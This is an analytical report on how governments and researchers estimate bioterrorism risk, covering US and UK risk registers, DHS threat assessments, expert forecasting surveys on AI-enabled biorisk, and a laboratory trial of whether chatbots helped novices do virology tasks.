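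Anthony defended the posting by saying that the report contained nothing specific about real threats, but a detailed account of an imaginary attack could still give someone ideas for a real one. The agent's name, the death toll and the cost are much safer to publish, although details that are harmless separately can become hazardous when combined (the mosaic effect).

### The UK National Risk Register

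The UK government publishes likelihoods in its *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, released on 14 July 2026. The register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, each with a "reasonable worst-case scenario". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

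The register places each risk in one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that the worst-case scenario occurs at least once in the assessment period. This period is two years for malicious risks, which can change quickly, and five years for all others.

The same band therefore means different things for an attack and a natural disaster. If the chance is the same every year, then

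yearly chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

where p is the chance over the whole period and t is its length in years. For an attack, the 5–25% band works out at about 2.5% to 13.4% a year. For a natural pandemic it is about 1.0% to 5.6% a year. A reader who sees a pandemic and an attack in the same band could wrongly conclude that they are equally likely.

The labels for the likelihood bands are even less reliable than the numbers. The guide calls the 5–25% likelihood of a pandemic "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a cyber attack in the same band as "highly unlikely".

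Impact also has five bands: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that "moderate" in the 2026 edition means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. In the 2023 edition, "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in costs, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. But the government assesses seven kinds of impact, including economic and environmental harm, and the most severe ones determine the score. A risk could therefore be rated catastrophic because of its cost, without killing more than 1,000 people.

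### What the British entries leave unsaid

The 2026 register has three entries for CBRN attacks, in different cells of its likelihood-impact matrix. Coverage of earlier editions shows that ratings vary with the scale of the attack. The Record reported that in 2023 a larger-scale attack had a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 1–5%, while ITPro reported that the impact of a small-scale one was "limited". BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) also described large-scale CBRN incidents as catastrophic but less likely than a pandemic.

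These ratings do not separate biological attacks from chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, from the 2023 edition, averages several scenarios. The two British precedents it gives are the murder of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium in 2006 and the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, neither of which was biological. If the chance of any CBRN attack of a certain size is 4%, the chance of a biological attack of that size could be from almost nothing to 4%.

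The agent is also missing, and the 2023 entry describes possible attackers only in broad terms. The 2026 guide says that the government monitors how AI affects the risks in the register, but its example is cyber attacks.

| Dimension | US anthrax scenario | UK entries on CBRN attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Universal Adversary" | Broad types of attacker |
| Agent class | Anthrax | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
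| Casualty scale | About 13,000, counting deaths or all casualties | An impact band, which may reflect other harms |
| Probability | None | A band, such as 1–5% for a larger attack in 2023 |
| Date | None | A two-year period |
| AI system and uplift | None | No separate estimate |

The British register gives a likelihood and a period but omits the agent and any precise death toll, roughly the reverse of the American scenarios.

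Figures from one document cannot fill the gaps in the other, because the 13,200 deaths are for one anthrax attack in the United States and the 1–5% likelihood is for a whole group of possible attacks in Britain. Multiplying them would give a meaningless figure of 132 to 660 expected deaths over two years.

Some of the British omissions are deliberate. The guide describes the register as "transparent by default" but says the government does not publish some highly sensitive areas. In the foreword to an earlier edition, the government said it left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. But publishing a separate likelihood band for biological attacks would tell an attacker very little.

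### Criticism of worst-case planning

State and local officials and outside experts told GAO that the American scenarios did not appear to reflect any risk assessment. They doubted the scenarios were plausible and asked why 12 of the 15 were terrorist attacks. The complaint grew stronger after Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. IRE's *Disaster planning focused on terror threats* describes a Newsweek report in which state emergency directors said FEMA had focused too much on terrorism. Bush's 2003 directives had called for preparing for all hazards, but according to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), DHS agreed to shift its focus only in 2005, after first responders complained.

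The number of terrorist scenarios is weak evidence that other disasters were neglected, because the list also included a major hurricane. The grants are better evidence, because GAO found that DHS's two largest grant programmes for states and first responders had largely focused on terrorist attacks. Local officials wanted equipment they could also use in the emergencies they faced more often.

The planners replied that they had wanted the smallest set of credible scenarios that covered the full range of response needs. That did not require ranking the risks, and rankings would have varied from place to place. They were also less worried about natural disasters because they had long experience with them and good data, but had neither for terrorism.

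This is a convincing defence of using the scenarios to find missing capabilities, but officials also wanted them to guide spending. Matt Mayer, who ran the DHS office for state and local preparedness, said "we live in a world of finite resources", and a department spokesman said the plan would help target those resources. Suppose two measures cost the same, and one would save 5,000 lives in an anthrax attack while the other would save 500 in a hurricane. The first is the better purchase only if the attack is more than a tenth as likely as the hurricane, so officials would need to know the relative likelihood of the two events as well as the death tolls.

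According to *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition*, some researchers treat the 15 scenarios as worst cases and estimate how likely each one is, so that governments can decide where to spend money. Others argue that CBRN attacks may be improbable because terrorists struggle to obtain the materials.

The British method has a different weakness, which is that planners may exclude most of the expected harm when they exclude highly unlikely extremes. In an invented example, a worst-case scenario with a 2% chance and 2,000 deaths contributes 40 expected deaths, while an excluded extreme with a 0.01% chance and 10 million deaths contributes 1,000. This matters most for contagious agents because their death tolls have no fixed limit.

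The government justifies the exclusion on the grounds that preparations should be proportionate, and a hospital system that planned for every conceivable extreme could afford little else. The government also doesn't present the scenarios as forecasts. In June 2026 UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, wrote that its own worst-case scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

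Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* suggests that planners should focus more on generic consequences and less on specific causes. The government already does some of this by keeping stockpiles and response teams for effects that many emergencies share. This approach makes the country less dependent on having predicted the right attack. It cannot replace a threat claim about AI, because such a claim concerns one particular cause.

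## Material threat determinations and the risk models behind them

The Project BioShield Act of 2004 created the material threat determination, a formal finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the US population enough to affect national security.

The government uses material threat determinations to help decide which agents are covered by a special fund for buying vaccines and treatments. Congress created the fund because diseases such as Ebola are so rare that companies have little reason to spend millions of dollars on products for them.

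### From an agent to a purchase

GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) and a federal web page, *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, describe the steps:

1. DHS picks an agent, normally one that ranks high in its terrorism risk assessments, which compare many agents.
2. Intelligence officials describe a plausible, high-consequence attack that terrorists might attempt if they wanted as many casualties as possible. DHS models the attack and estimates how many people the agent would reach, and at what dose. This is the material threat assessment.
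3. If the consequences are serious enough, the Secretary issues a determination.
4. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses the exposure figures to model how many people would fall ill, need hospital care or die.
5. HHS decides which medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and devices) the country needs. If nothing suitable exists, the two departments can jointly recommend using the BioShield fund.

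The second step involves the most guesswork. At a July 2005 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Project BioShield* (2007), DHS intelligence official Karen Morr called the assessments "speculative". DHS considered what terrorist groups in general could do, but did not base any scenario on a known group or a specific plot. Morr warned that overestimating attackers would inflate the projected casualties and the orders for medicine, while underestimating them would leave the country unprepared.

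John Vitko, who ran DHS's work on biological countermeasures, said at the same hearing that some key parameters were uncertain by factors of 10 to 100. If the number of people exposed were proportional to a parameter that was uncertain by a factor of 100, estimates for the same scenario could range from 1,000 people exposed to 100,000.

Vitko defended this approach by arguing that a lack of intelligence about a threat does not mean there is no threat. This is reasonable for officials ordering medicines that take years to develop, but it has misled the United States before. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes a 1942 assessment that relied on what was technically feasible because there was little evidence about the enemy. It wrongly assumed that Germany had a biological weapons programme. The American programme that followed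 had cost more than $44 million by the end of the war.

The assessments also don't estimate how likely anyone is to use the agent in an attack. For that reason, HHS objected when GAO called them "risk" assessments. GAO kept the word, arguing that the assessments supply some of the components of risk. HHS's point matters more to someone reading a determination, which in effect finds only that the attack in the scenario, if terrorists carried it out, would be bad enough to affect national security.

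### What an outsider can check

| Part of the process | What is public | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and finding | The agent's name and whether it has a determination | Which agents are on the list, and how the list changes |
| Scenario | Only the general method | Nothing about a particular attack |
| People exposed | No figures | Nothing |
| HHS's models | The general method, and the agents HHS had modelled by 2011 | Whether HHS had modelled an agent, but not how many deaths it estimated |
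| Purchases | Some contracts | What the government ordered and the price |

In November 2004 HHS ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million. Such purchases are weak evidence about the scenarios, because the size of an order also depends on the budget, the number of doses each person needs and what is already in the stockpile.

DHS has not published a minimum number of casualties for a determination, so an outsider cannot tell whether the scenario for a particular agent involves 1,000 deaths or a million. If someone writes that "AI could help terrorists use plague, which the government considers a material threat", the determination supports the choice of agent. It does not support any particular actor, death toll, probability or date, and it does not address AI.

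Outsiders also cannot assume that DHS finished an assessment before it issued the determination. By July 2005 the Secretary had issued determinations for smallpox, anthrax, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear devices, but Morr said that DHS had completed only the anthrax assessment. DHS was still working on a smallpox assessment in May 2011, though it may have been replacing an earlier version.

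By June 2011 DHS had assessed 17 agents or groups of agents and issued determinations for 14. The other three suggest that an assessment does not lead automatically to a determination, although DHS may still have been considering them.

### The public list

The agents with determinations appear on a longer list of priorities for medical countermeasures. The latest public version is ASPR's *PHEMCE High-Priority Threats* (2024). ASPR is the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies, and PHEMCE is a group of federal agencies that coordinates work on countermeasures.

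| Type | With a determination | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Anthrax, including multidrug-resistant anthrax; botulism; Ebola; glanders; Marburg; melioidosis; plague; SARS-related coronaviruses, including the one that causes COVID-19; smallpox; tularemia; typhus | Pandemic influenza; emerging infectious diseases |
| Chemical | Nerve agents; cyanide salts; hydrogen cyanide; pharmaceutical-based agents, including opioids; vesicants (blister agents) | Chlorine; phosgene |
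| Radiological and nuclear | Radiological and nuclear agents | None |

A threat can get onto this list because it has a material threat determination or because PHEMCE's leaders think it could threaten national health security. A threat without a determination can still be a high priority. Pandemic influenza has none, yet it accounts for the largest planned investment in any single threat.

In 2005 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the process was too slow. He said CDC had identified 60 dangerous pathogens and DHS had completed only four assessments in a year, so all 60 would take 15 years. Four was the number of determinations, so DHS was even slower than he said. The subcommittee's chairman, Peter King, asked whether the process put too much emphasis on a "one-bug/one-drug approach", meaning a separate medicine for each agent.

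Vitko replied that DHS had started with the agents experts widely considered most worrying, and that a broader assessment would guide later purchases. That assessment would cover all of CDC's Category A and B agents, some in Category C, and some potential engineered threats. DHS did not have to find that all 60 pathogens threatened national security.

The biological part of the list has changed very little. The 2011 and 2024 versions each contain 12 biological agents with determinations, counting each form of anthrax separately, and 11 appear in both. The 2024 version adds SARS-related coronaviruses and omits Junin virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. ASPR does not explain the omission. DHS may have withdrawn the determination, or Junin may no longer be a priority. The chemical part has changed more, since none of the 14 determinations in 2011 was for a chemical agent.

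This stability may be justified, because smallpox is no less dangerous than it was in 2011. But without the scenarios, an outsider cannot tell whether the list is unchanged because the threats are stable or because officials have neglected it.

Like other lists of named agents, the list of material threat determinations is of little use for assessing claims about AI-designed agents. Multidrug-resistant anthrax is its only biological entry defined by an added trait. A new virus would come under "emerging infectious diseases", which has no determination. A warning about such a virus therefore has no determination to support it, but that absence isn't evidence against the warning.

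### Spending on threats without a name

Officials now plan to spend most of the money on countermeasures that do not depend on naming the agent in advance. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, estimates that HHS agencies need $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. About $43 billion of this (65%) is for emerging infectious diseases and for products that work against several threats or unknown ones. Examples include broad-spectrum antivirals, which act on many viruses, and vaccine technologies that developers can adapt to a new disease.

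These figures are estimates of need, and ASPR made them without considering competing priorities. Congress gave HHS $6.7 billion for this work in 2025, and the president requested the same amount for 2026. If funding stayed at that level, the agencies would be $33.5 billion short, half of what they say they need. Most of the planned growth had not begun by 2026. The estimate for BARDA, which funds late-stage development, rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. The 65% is therefore better evidence of planned purchases than of completed ones.

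### The risk assessment of 2006

DHS sent its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment to the White House in January 2006. According to Okutani, the contractor Battelle had completed it in nine months. The assessment is classified, but a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed it in a 2008 report. The report's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains how DHS ranked 28 agents by the number of deaths it expected from each.

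The model was an event tree, a method DHS took from studies of nuclear reactor safety. It divided an attack into 17 stages, and at each stage the tree branched into several possible outcomes. Some branches were choices by the attackers, and others were chances for the authorities to stop them. Each complete path through the tree was a scenario, although some paths ended early because the attack failed.

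DHS found the probability of each scenario by multiplying the chances of its branches, as in the four-stage formula of Anterola and colleagues. Here, though, some of the factors were the chances that attackers would *choose* something, such as a particular agent. The model then multiplied the probability of each scenario by its deaths and added up the results for each agent:

risk = sum of P(scenario) × deaths in that scenario

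One agent had 1,184 scenarios and another had 192,928. Given that attackers had chosen an agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and killed tens of thousands of people. A scenario with that probability and 20,000 deaths would add 0.000002 deaths to the agent's expected toll, and 100,000 such scenarios would add 0.2. Each agent's rank therefore depended on the sum of many very small contributions.

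The probabilities came from experts, most of whom worked for Battelle. Their judgements about which agent attackers would choose strongly affected the ranking, because three of the 28 agents together had an 80% chance of being chosen. The committee wanted DHS to show these probabilities next to the results, so that readers could see whether an agent ranked high because it was deadly or because experts expected attackers to choose it.

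### Attackers who adapt

The committee objected mainly to giving attackers' choices fixed probabilities. Terrorists can see what a government has done and change their plans, whereas a reactor valve fails at the same rate whether or not engineers have prepared for it.

In an invented example, experts think there is an 80% chance that attackers will use agent X, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 20% chance that they will use agent Y, which would kill 900. The expected toll is

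0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 900 = 980

The government then stockpiles a drug that limits deaths from X to 100. With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls to 260, so the drug seems to prevent almost three-quarters of the deaths. But if the attackers learn about the drug and switch to Y, 900 people die, only 8% fewer than the expected toll without the drug.

In the 2006 model, even a major discovery about how harmful an agent was would not have changed the estimated probability that attackers would choose it. The same flaw could hide an effect of AI. If a chatbot made one agent much easier to produce, attackers would probably choose that agent more often, but the model would keep using the old probability until someone asked the experts for a new estimate.

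The National Academies committee recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and try to achieve as much as they can. It said this approach did not require predicting what terrorists would do and would give a conservative estimate of the risk. The estimate is conservative in that it may be too high, because real attackers may not know which option would do the most harm. The method is good for testing defences but, like the planning scenarios, does not estimate how likely an attack is.

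### Rankings without deaths

DHS also divided every result by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, and it left the constant out of its report. Readers could see when one agent had twice the risk of another, but not whether the two risks were 10 and 5 expected deaths or 10,000 and 5,000.

The committee illustrated the problem with a hypothetical set of new defences that cut the expected harm from every agent to a third. The published ranking would not change, so officials would see no benefit from the money they had spent. Secrecy does not explain the omission, because the figures would have been classified with or without the adjustment. The committee suspected that DHS had meant well and wanted to soften some stark numbers.

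The committee found a plain mathematical error as well. The model allowed for attackers who succeed once and then try again. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the attackers continue until the authorities stop them, the expected number of successful attacks is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

With λ at 0.9, a value the committee chose as an illustration, the model should multiply deaths by 10. DHS's first formula gave 1.25, which would have made the toll about eight times too low. After the committee pointed out the mistake, a new formula gave 91, which would have made the toll about nine times too high.

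The committee also questioned ranking agents one by one. An inexpensive measure might work against several agents that each rank fairly low, and someone looking only at the top of the list would miss it. The same reasoning supports spending on countermeasures that work against many agents.

These flaws matter for the public list because DHS uses its risk assessments to choose which agents to examine more closely. The flaws cannot explain the first four determinations, because DHS issued those before it finished the 2006 assessment.

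### Missing procedures and DHS's replies

In 2011 GAO found that neither DHS nor HHS had written procedures for producing its assessments. DHS had consulted other departments in at least four ways for its 17 material threat assessments. For most, it discussed the scenario with HHS at the start, and for some it also held one or two workshops. For one it did neither. HHS officials complained that they generally had no part in the key decisions, although they had to use the results to decide what medicine to buy. In 2008 they had refused to sign a draft agreement with DHS, partly because they were concerned about how much say they would have over the assumptions and data.

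DHS officials answered that nobody had required them to write procedures and that they had relied on personal relationships. They had sometimes skipped workshops to save on travel and contacted experts directly instead. They agreed that written procedures were a good idea and planned to have them by June 2012, nine months later than they had first told GAO. DHS also accepted GAO's recommendation to set interim deadlines. HHS generally agreed with the findings about its own modelling, but said its methods kept improving and the agents differed too much for a standard template.

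Written procedures would have made the findings easier to compare, since two agents may have been added to the public list through quite different processes. They would not have made the scenarios more accurate.

DHS answered the National Research Council's criticisms in a new version of the risk assessment, released in May 2017. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2017), officials said they had acted on 12 of the 13 recommendations. They had added models of how an adversary makes decisions and had begun to record whether experts' answers came from official reporting or their own opinion. The new version covered 37 agents and drew on a survey of 15 experts.

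DHS rejected the recommendation to use single probabilities instead of ranges. The committee had argued that ranges added work without changing the expected result. For example, if the chance of a branch is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the average outcome is the same as if the chance were 20%. DHS kept the ranges to show how confident the experts were, which is sensible because DHS also uses confidence in the data to decide what to research next.

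DHS also said it had become more open and had put its models and methods on a secure website for people with access. Everyone else has to rely on reviewers such as GAO, which did not independently assess whether the 2017 changes had fixed the problems.

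## Probability estimates with stated actors, deaths and dates

DHS keeps the probabilities in its risk models secret. Since 2025, researchers outside government have published their own probabilities and stated which actors, death tolls or years these apply to.

The largest of these exercises is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They asked 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, the same question. The median expert answered 0.3%.

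The respondents then re-estimated the risk under 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about troubleshooting experiments. The median expert's estimate for 2028 rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Some came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so the group may overrepresent people who were already worried about the subject.

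The question specifies the death toll and the year but not the actor or the agent. "Human-caused" covers both state programmes and lone attackers, and FRI explicitly included laboratory accidents in a later survey. If the experts in the first survey also counted accidents, the chance they gave to an attack of that size is at most 0.3%.

The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The two measures would therefore remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The memo's more detailed description of this scenario also requires developers to keep their models' weights private, which is a much stronger condition because it rules out downloadable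 models. The 90% also rests on the experts' judgement about measures they assumed were in place, and nobody has measured the effect of those measures on epidemics.

### A condition that came true early

Most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Experts do not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now, because an early result can change what a forecaster thinks the test means. Someone who expected AI to pass it in the 2030s may decide that AI is improving faster than expected and that the risk is therefore higher. Or they may decide that the test was easier than they thought and is weaker evidence about real laboratory work.

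In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later FRI survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3's result. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, which suggests that forecasters did not move to 1.5%. The new question also counted an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the estimate should have been slightly higher, if anything. However, the two surveys had different respondents, which may explain part of the result.

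The 77 forecasters' answers varied widely around that median. A quarter gave 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. These two figures differ by a factor of 200, while the AI scenario in the first survey raised the median only fivefold. The estimate therefore depends far more on a forecaster's general view of the risk than on the AI condition.

### A model of lone attackers

The survey asked for a single overall probability. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, builds one from its parts. He considers only lone actors or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic with a virus. Anthrax and state programmes are outside the model. Its formula is

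expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

where

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money;
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police;
- R is the chance that such a person tries in a given year;
- E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which here means at least 10,000 deaths;
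- D is the number of deaths if it does.

The first five factors give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and D converts that probability into deaths. Righetti estimates the factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for other science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else.

He then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a known virus, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the 0.15% estimate and 0.15% to 13% for the 1.0% estimate.

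The number of people able to make a virus and overcome the other obstacles grows elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti assumes that they are much less likely to try than people with one.

He also assumes that people without such doctorates become twice as likely to try once AI makes success more likely. The government's 2006 event tree could not make this kind of adjustment because it kept attackers' choices fixed. The adjustment matters because the factors multiply. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' chance of laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one in a million. If both rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

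In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly probability rises from about 1.05% to 1.3%, while expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A threat claim that gave only a probability would leave out most of this difference.

The estimates with and without AI share much of their uncertainty, so comparing them is still informative even though the ranges are wide and the top of the range without AI (1.4%) is higher than the central estimate with it (1.0%). Someone who thinks that E should be ten times lower would get 0.015% and 0.1%, which is still a sevenfold increase. The ratio depends mainly on how AI changes people's abilities and their willingness to attack, so it is less sensitive than the probabilities to mistakes about epidemics.

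Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. They read a draft with his reasoning before answering, which may have pulled their estimates towards his.

### Deaths per epidemic

The model's main result is a rise of 0.85 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic and 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing one by the other gives the average number of deaths in each additional epidemic:

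12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

This is lower than the 2.5 million that Righetti uses for D because the headline figures are medians from many simulations, a few of which have enormous death tolls. If nine simulations in ten gave 1,000 deaths and the tenth gave 100,000, the median would be 1,000 but the average would be 10,900. An "expected" number of deaths is normally the average. If the model's results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values, the reported range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths implies an average of roughly 60,000 a year in the main AI scenario, about four times the published median of 14,000.

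Either figure is an average over many years, and with a 1% yearly chance, about 99 in 100 of those years would have no such epidemic. Righetti writes that his scenario would meet OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. An epidemic that kills a million people clearly would. It is less clear that a yearly average of 12,000 deaths can be compared with the definition, which may refer to actual deaths.

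The survey contains no average death toll, so it gives only a minimum. The median expert's estimate rose by 1.2 percentage points, and each epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people:

0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 additional expected deaths a year

This is a minimum if AI does not make the epidemics that would have happened anyway less deadly. It is also based on the difference between two medians, so it's possible that no individual expert gave exactly that increase.

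The survey's figure of 1,200 deaths is a minimum and the model's 12,000 is a central estimate, so the two are not directly comparable. If each additional epidemic in the survey killed 1.4 million people, as in the model, the survey's increase would mean about 17,000 deaths a year, slightly more than the model's figure.

### Why the two baselines differ

It would also be a mistake to compare the two baselines directly and conclude that lone attackers account for half of the total risk, because 0.15% is half of 0.3%. The estimates answer different questions:

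| Dimension | FRI survey | Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone, probably including people who cause accidents | Lone actors and very small groups |
| Agent class | Anything that causes an epidemic | Viruses that can cause an epidemic |
| Casualty scale | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 10,000 deaths |
| Date | 2028 | Any one year |
| AI condition | For example, matching top virologists on a written test | A trial result and a judgement of attack plans |
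| Probability | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% | 0.15%, rising to 1.0% |

The model covers fewer actors than the survey but also includes smaller epidemics. A lone attacker who killed 50,000 people would count only in the model, and a state that killed a million would count only in the survey. Neither event contains the other, so the rule about nested claims does not determine which should be more likely.

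The difference in death tolls may not matter much, depending on what Righetti's 90% range for D (100,000 to 10 million deaths) describes. If it describes how individual epidemics vary, about 95% of them would reach the survey's casualty scale. If it describes uncertainty about the average epidemic, the share could be much smaller.

The two estimates are also not independent. Righetti co-authored the survey and used its answers to help set his factors. The five superforecasters who reviewed his model had also taken part in the survey. FRI recommended them for the quality of their answers, and he did not know their views beforehand. The broad agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than similar numbers from two separate groups would be.

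### A laboratory test of one factor

L, the share of people who could make a virus, is among the least certain parts of the model, but a laboratory trial can measure something close to it. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, did this for one actor tier at one attack stage. In that trial, 5.2% of the novices with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

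The 153 participants had up to 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. The chatbots' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested what the models could do for novices without that protection.

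The trial left out several stages of an attack, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and releasing an agent. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as a single procedure. The results bear on the model's L for people with little training, and hardly at all on the other factors.

So few people finished that chance had a large effect on the result, which is why the confidence interval is wide (0.24 to 2.62). If just two more chatbot users had finished, the ratio of the two success rates would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79, and the main result would have been a slight benefit from chatbots. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would succeed. At the success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting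 a tripling.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives a narrower range, from 0.69 to 2.4 times the success of the internet group. The researchers got this range by pooling results across tasks. Pooling is a sensible way to get more information from a small trial, but they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had committed to in advance.

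Chatbots seem to have helped with some of the work. On one core task, 69% of the chatbot group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, and the chatbot group did so about six days sooner. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Participants who used chatbots more were no more successful on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone do a procedure may teach manual skills better than reading about it.

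These results qualify an argument in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a general-purpose model can now supply the knowledge and procedural expertise novices used to lack, because the paper's evidence comes only from work at a computer.

The trial also roughly tests Righetti's threshold of an additional 10% of science graduates. The chatbot group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with an approximate 95% interval from 10 points lower to 7 points higher, which excludes an increase of 10 points. The comparison is imperfect because his threshold allows graduates three months, while the trial allowed eight weeks and most participants were still students. On the other hand, the trial used a harmless virus that is easier to make than the one in his threshold. So the chatbots of mid-2025 had probably not reached his threshold, at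 least when used by people with four hours of training in using them.

Righetti, a senior author of the trial, warned in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Participants may be slow to learn to use the models well. In the trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment can help a model identify what went wrong. Other people may also build tools on top of a model months after its release. He thinks trials of expert teams working on novel weapons are essential but would be much harder to run, because it is harder to recruit experts, define success and do the work safely.

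### What forecasters expected, and how they changed their minds

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial's result before they knew it. Their median predictions were much too high:

| Group | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who do a task every day underestimate how hard it is for a beginner. But their medians imply that chatbots would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, so the virologists' forecast of uplift was closer to the result when measured as a ratio. Neither comparison is very reliable, because there were only 17 virologists.

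Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This small change is reasonable, even after such a large error about the trial. The trial bears on one factor for one group of people, while the outbreak question also includes states, trained scientists and accidents. A forecaster who thought most of the risk came from states had little reason to change an estimate because undergraduates had struggled in a laboratory.

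Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine that a 2026 repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with chatbots and 5% without. Under that scenario, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. After seeing the 2025 figures, however, the forecasters predicted that only 7% of the chatbot group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. As of October 2026, no repeat with 2026 models is publicly known.

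The forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk were also closer together in the second survey. By then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved their estimates towards the group's without any new evidence about outbreaks.

### Precise numbers for unprecedented events

As far as Righetti knows, nobody has ever deliberately caused an epidemic of this kind, so there are no past attacks that could confirm a figure such as 0.15%. The objection to publishing the figure is that readers will mistake a judgement for a measurement. He acknowledges that experts using similar models can reach vastly different conclusions, as two did about nuclear terrorism. Because terrorist attacks are rare, many specialists recommend combining numbers with a discussion of the evidence that the numbers cannot capture.

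*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* raises the more basic problem that theories of how AI would lead to biological harm are uncertain. Multiplying probabilities more carefully will not correct an estimate if the model behind it leaves out an important route to an attack or includes an unrealistic one.

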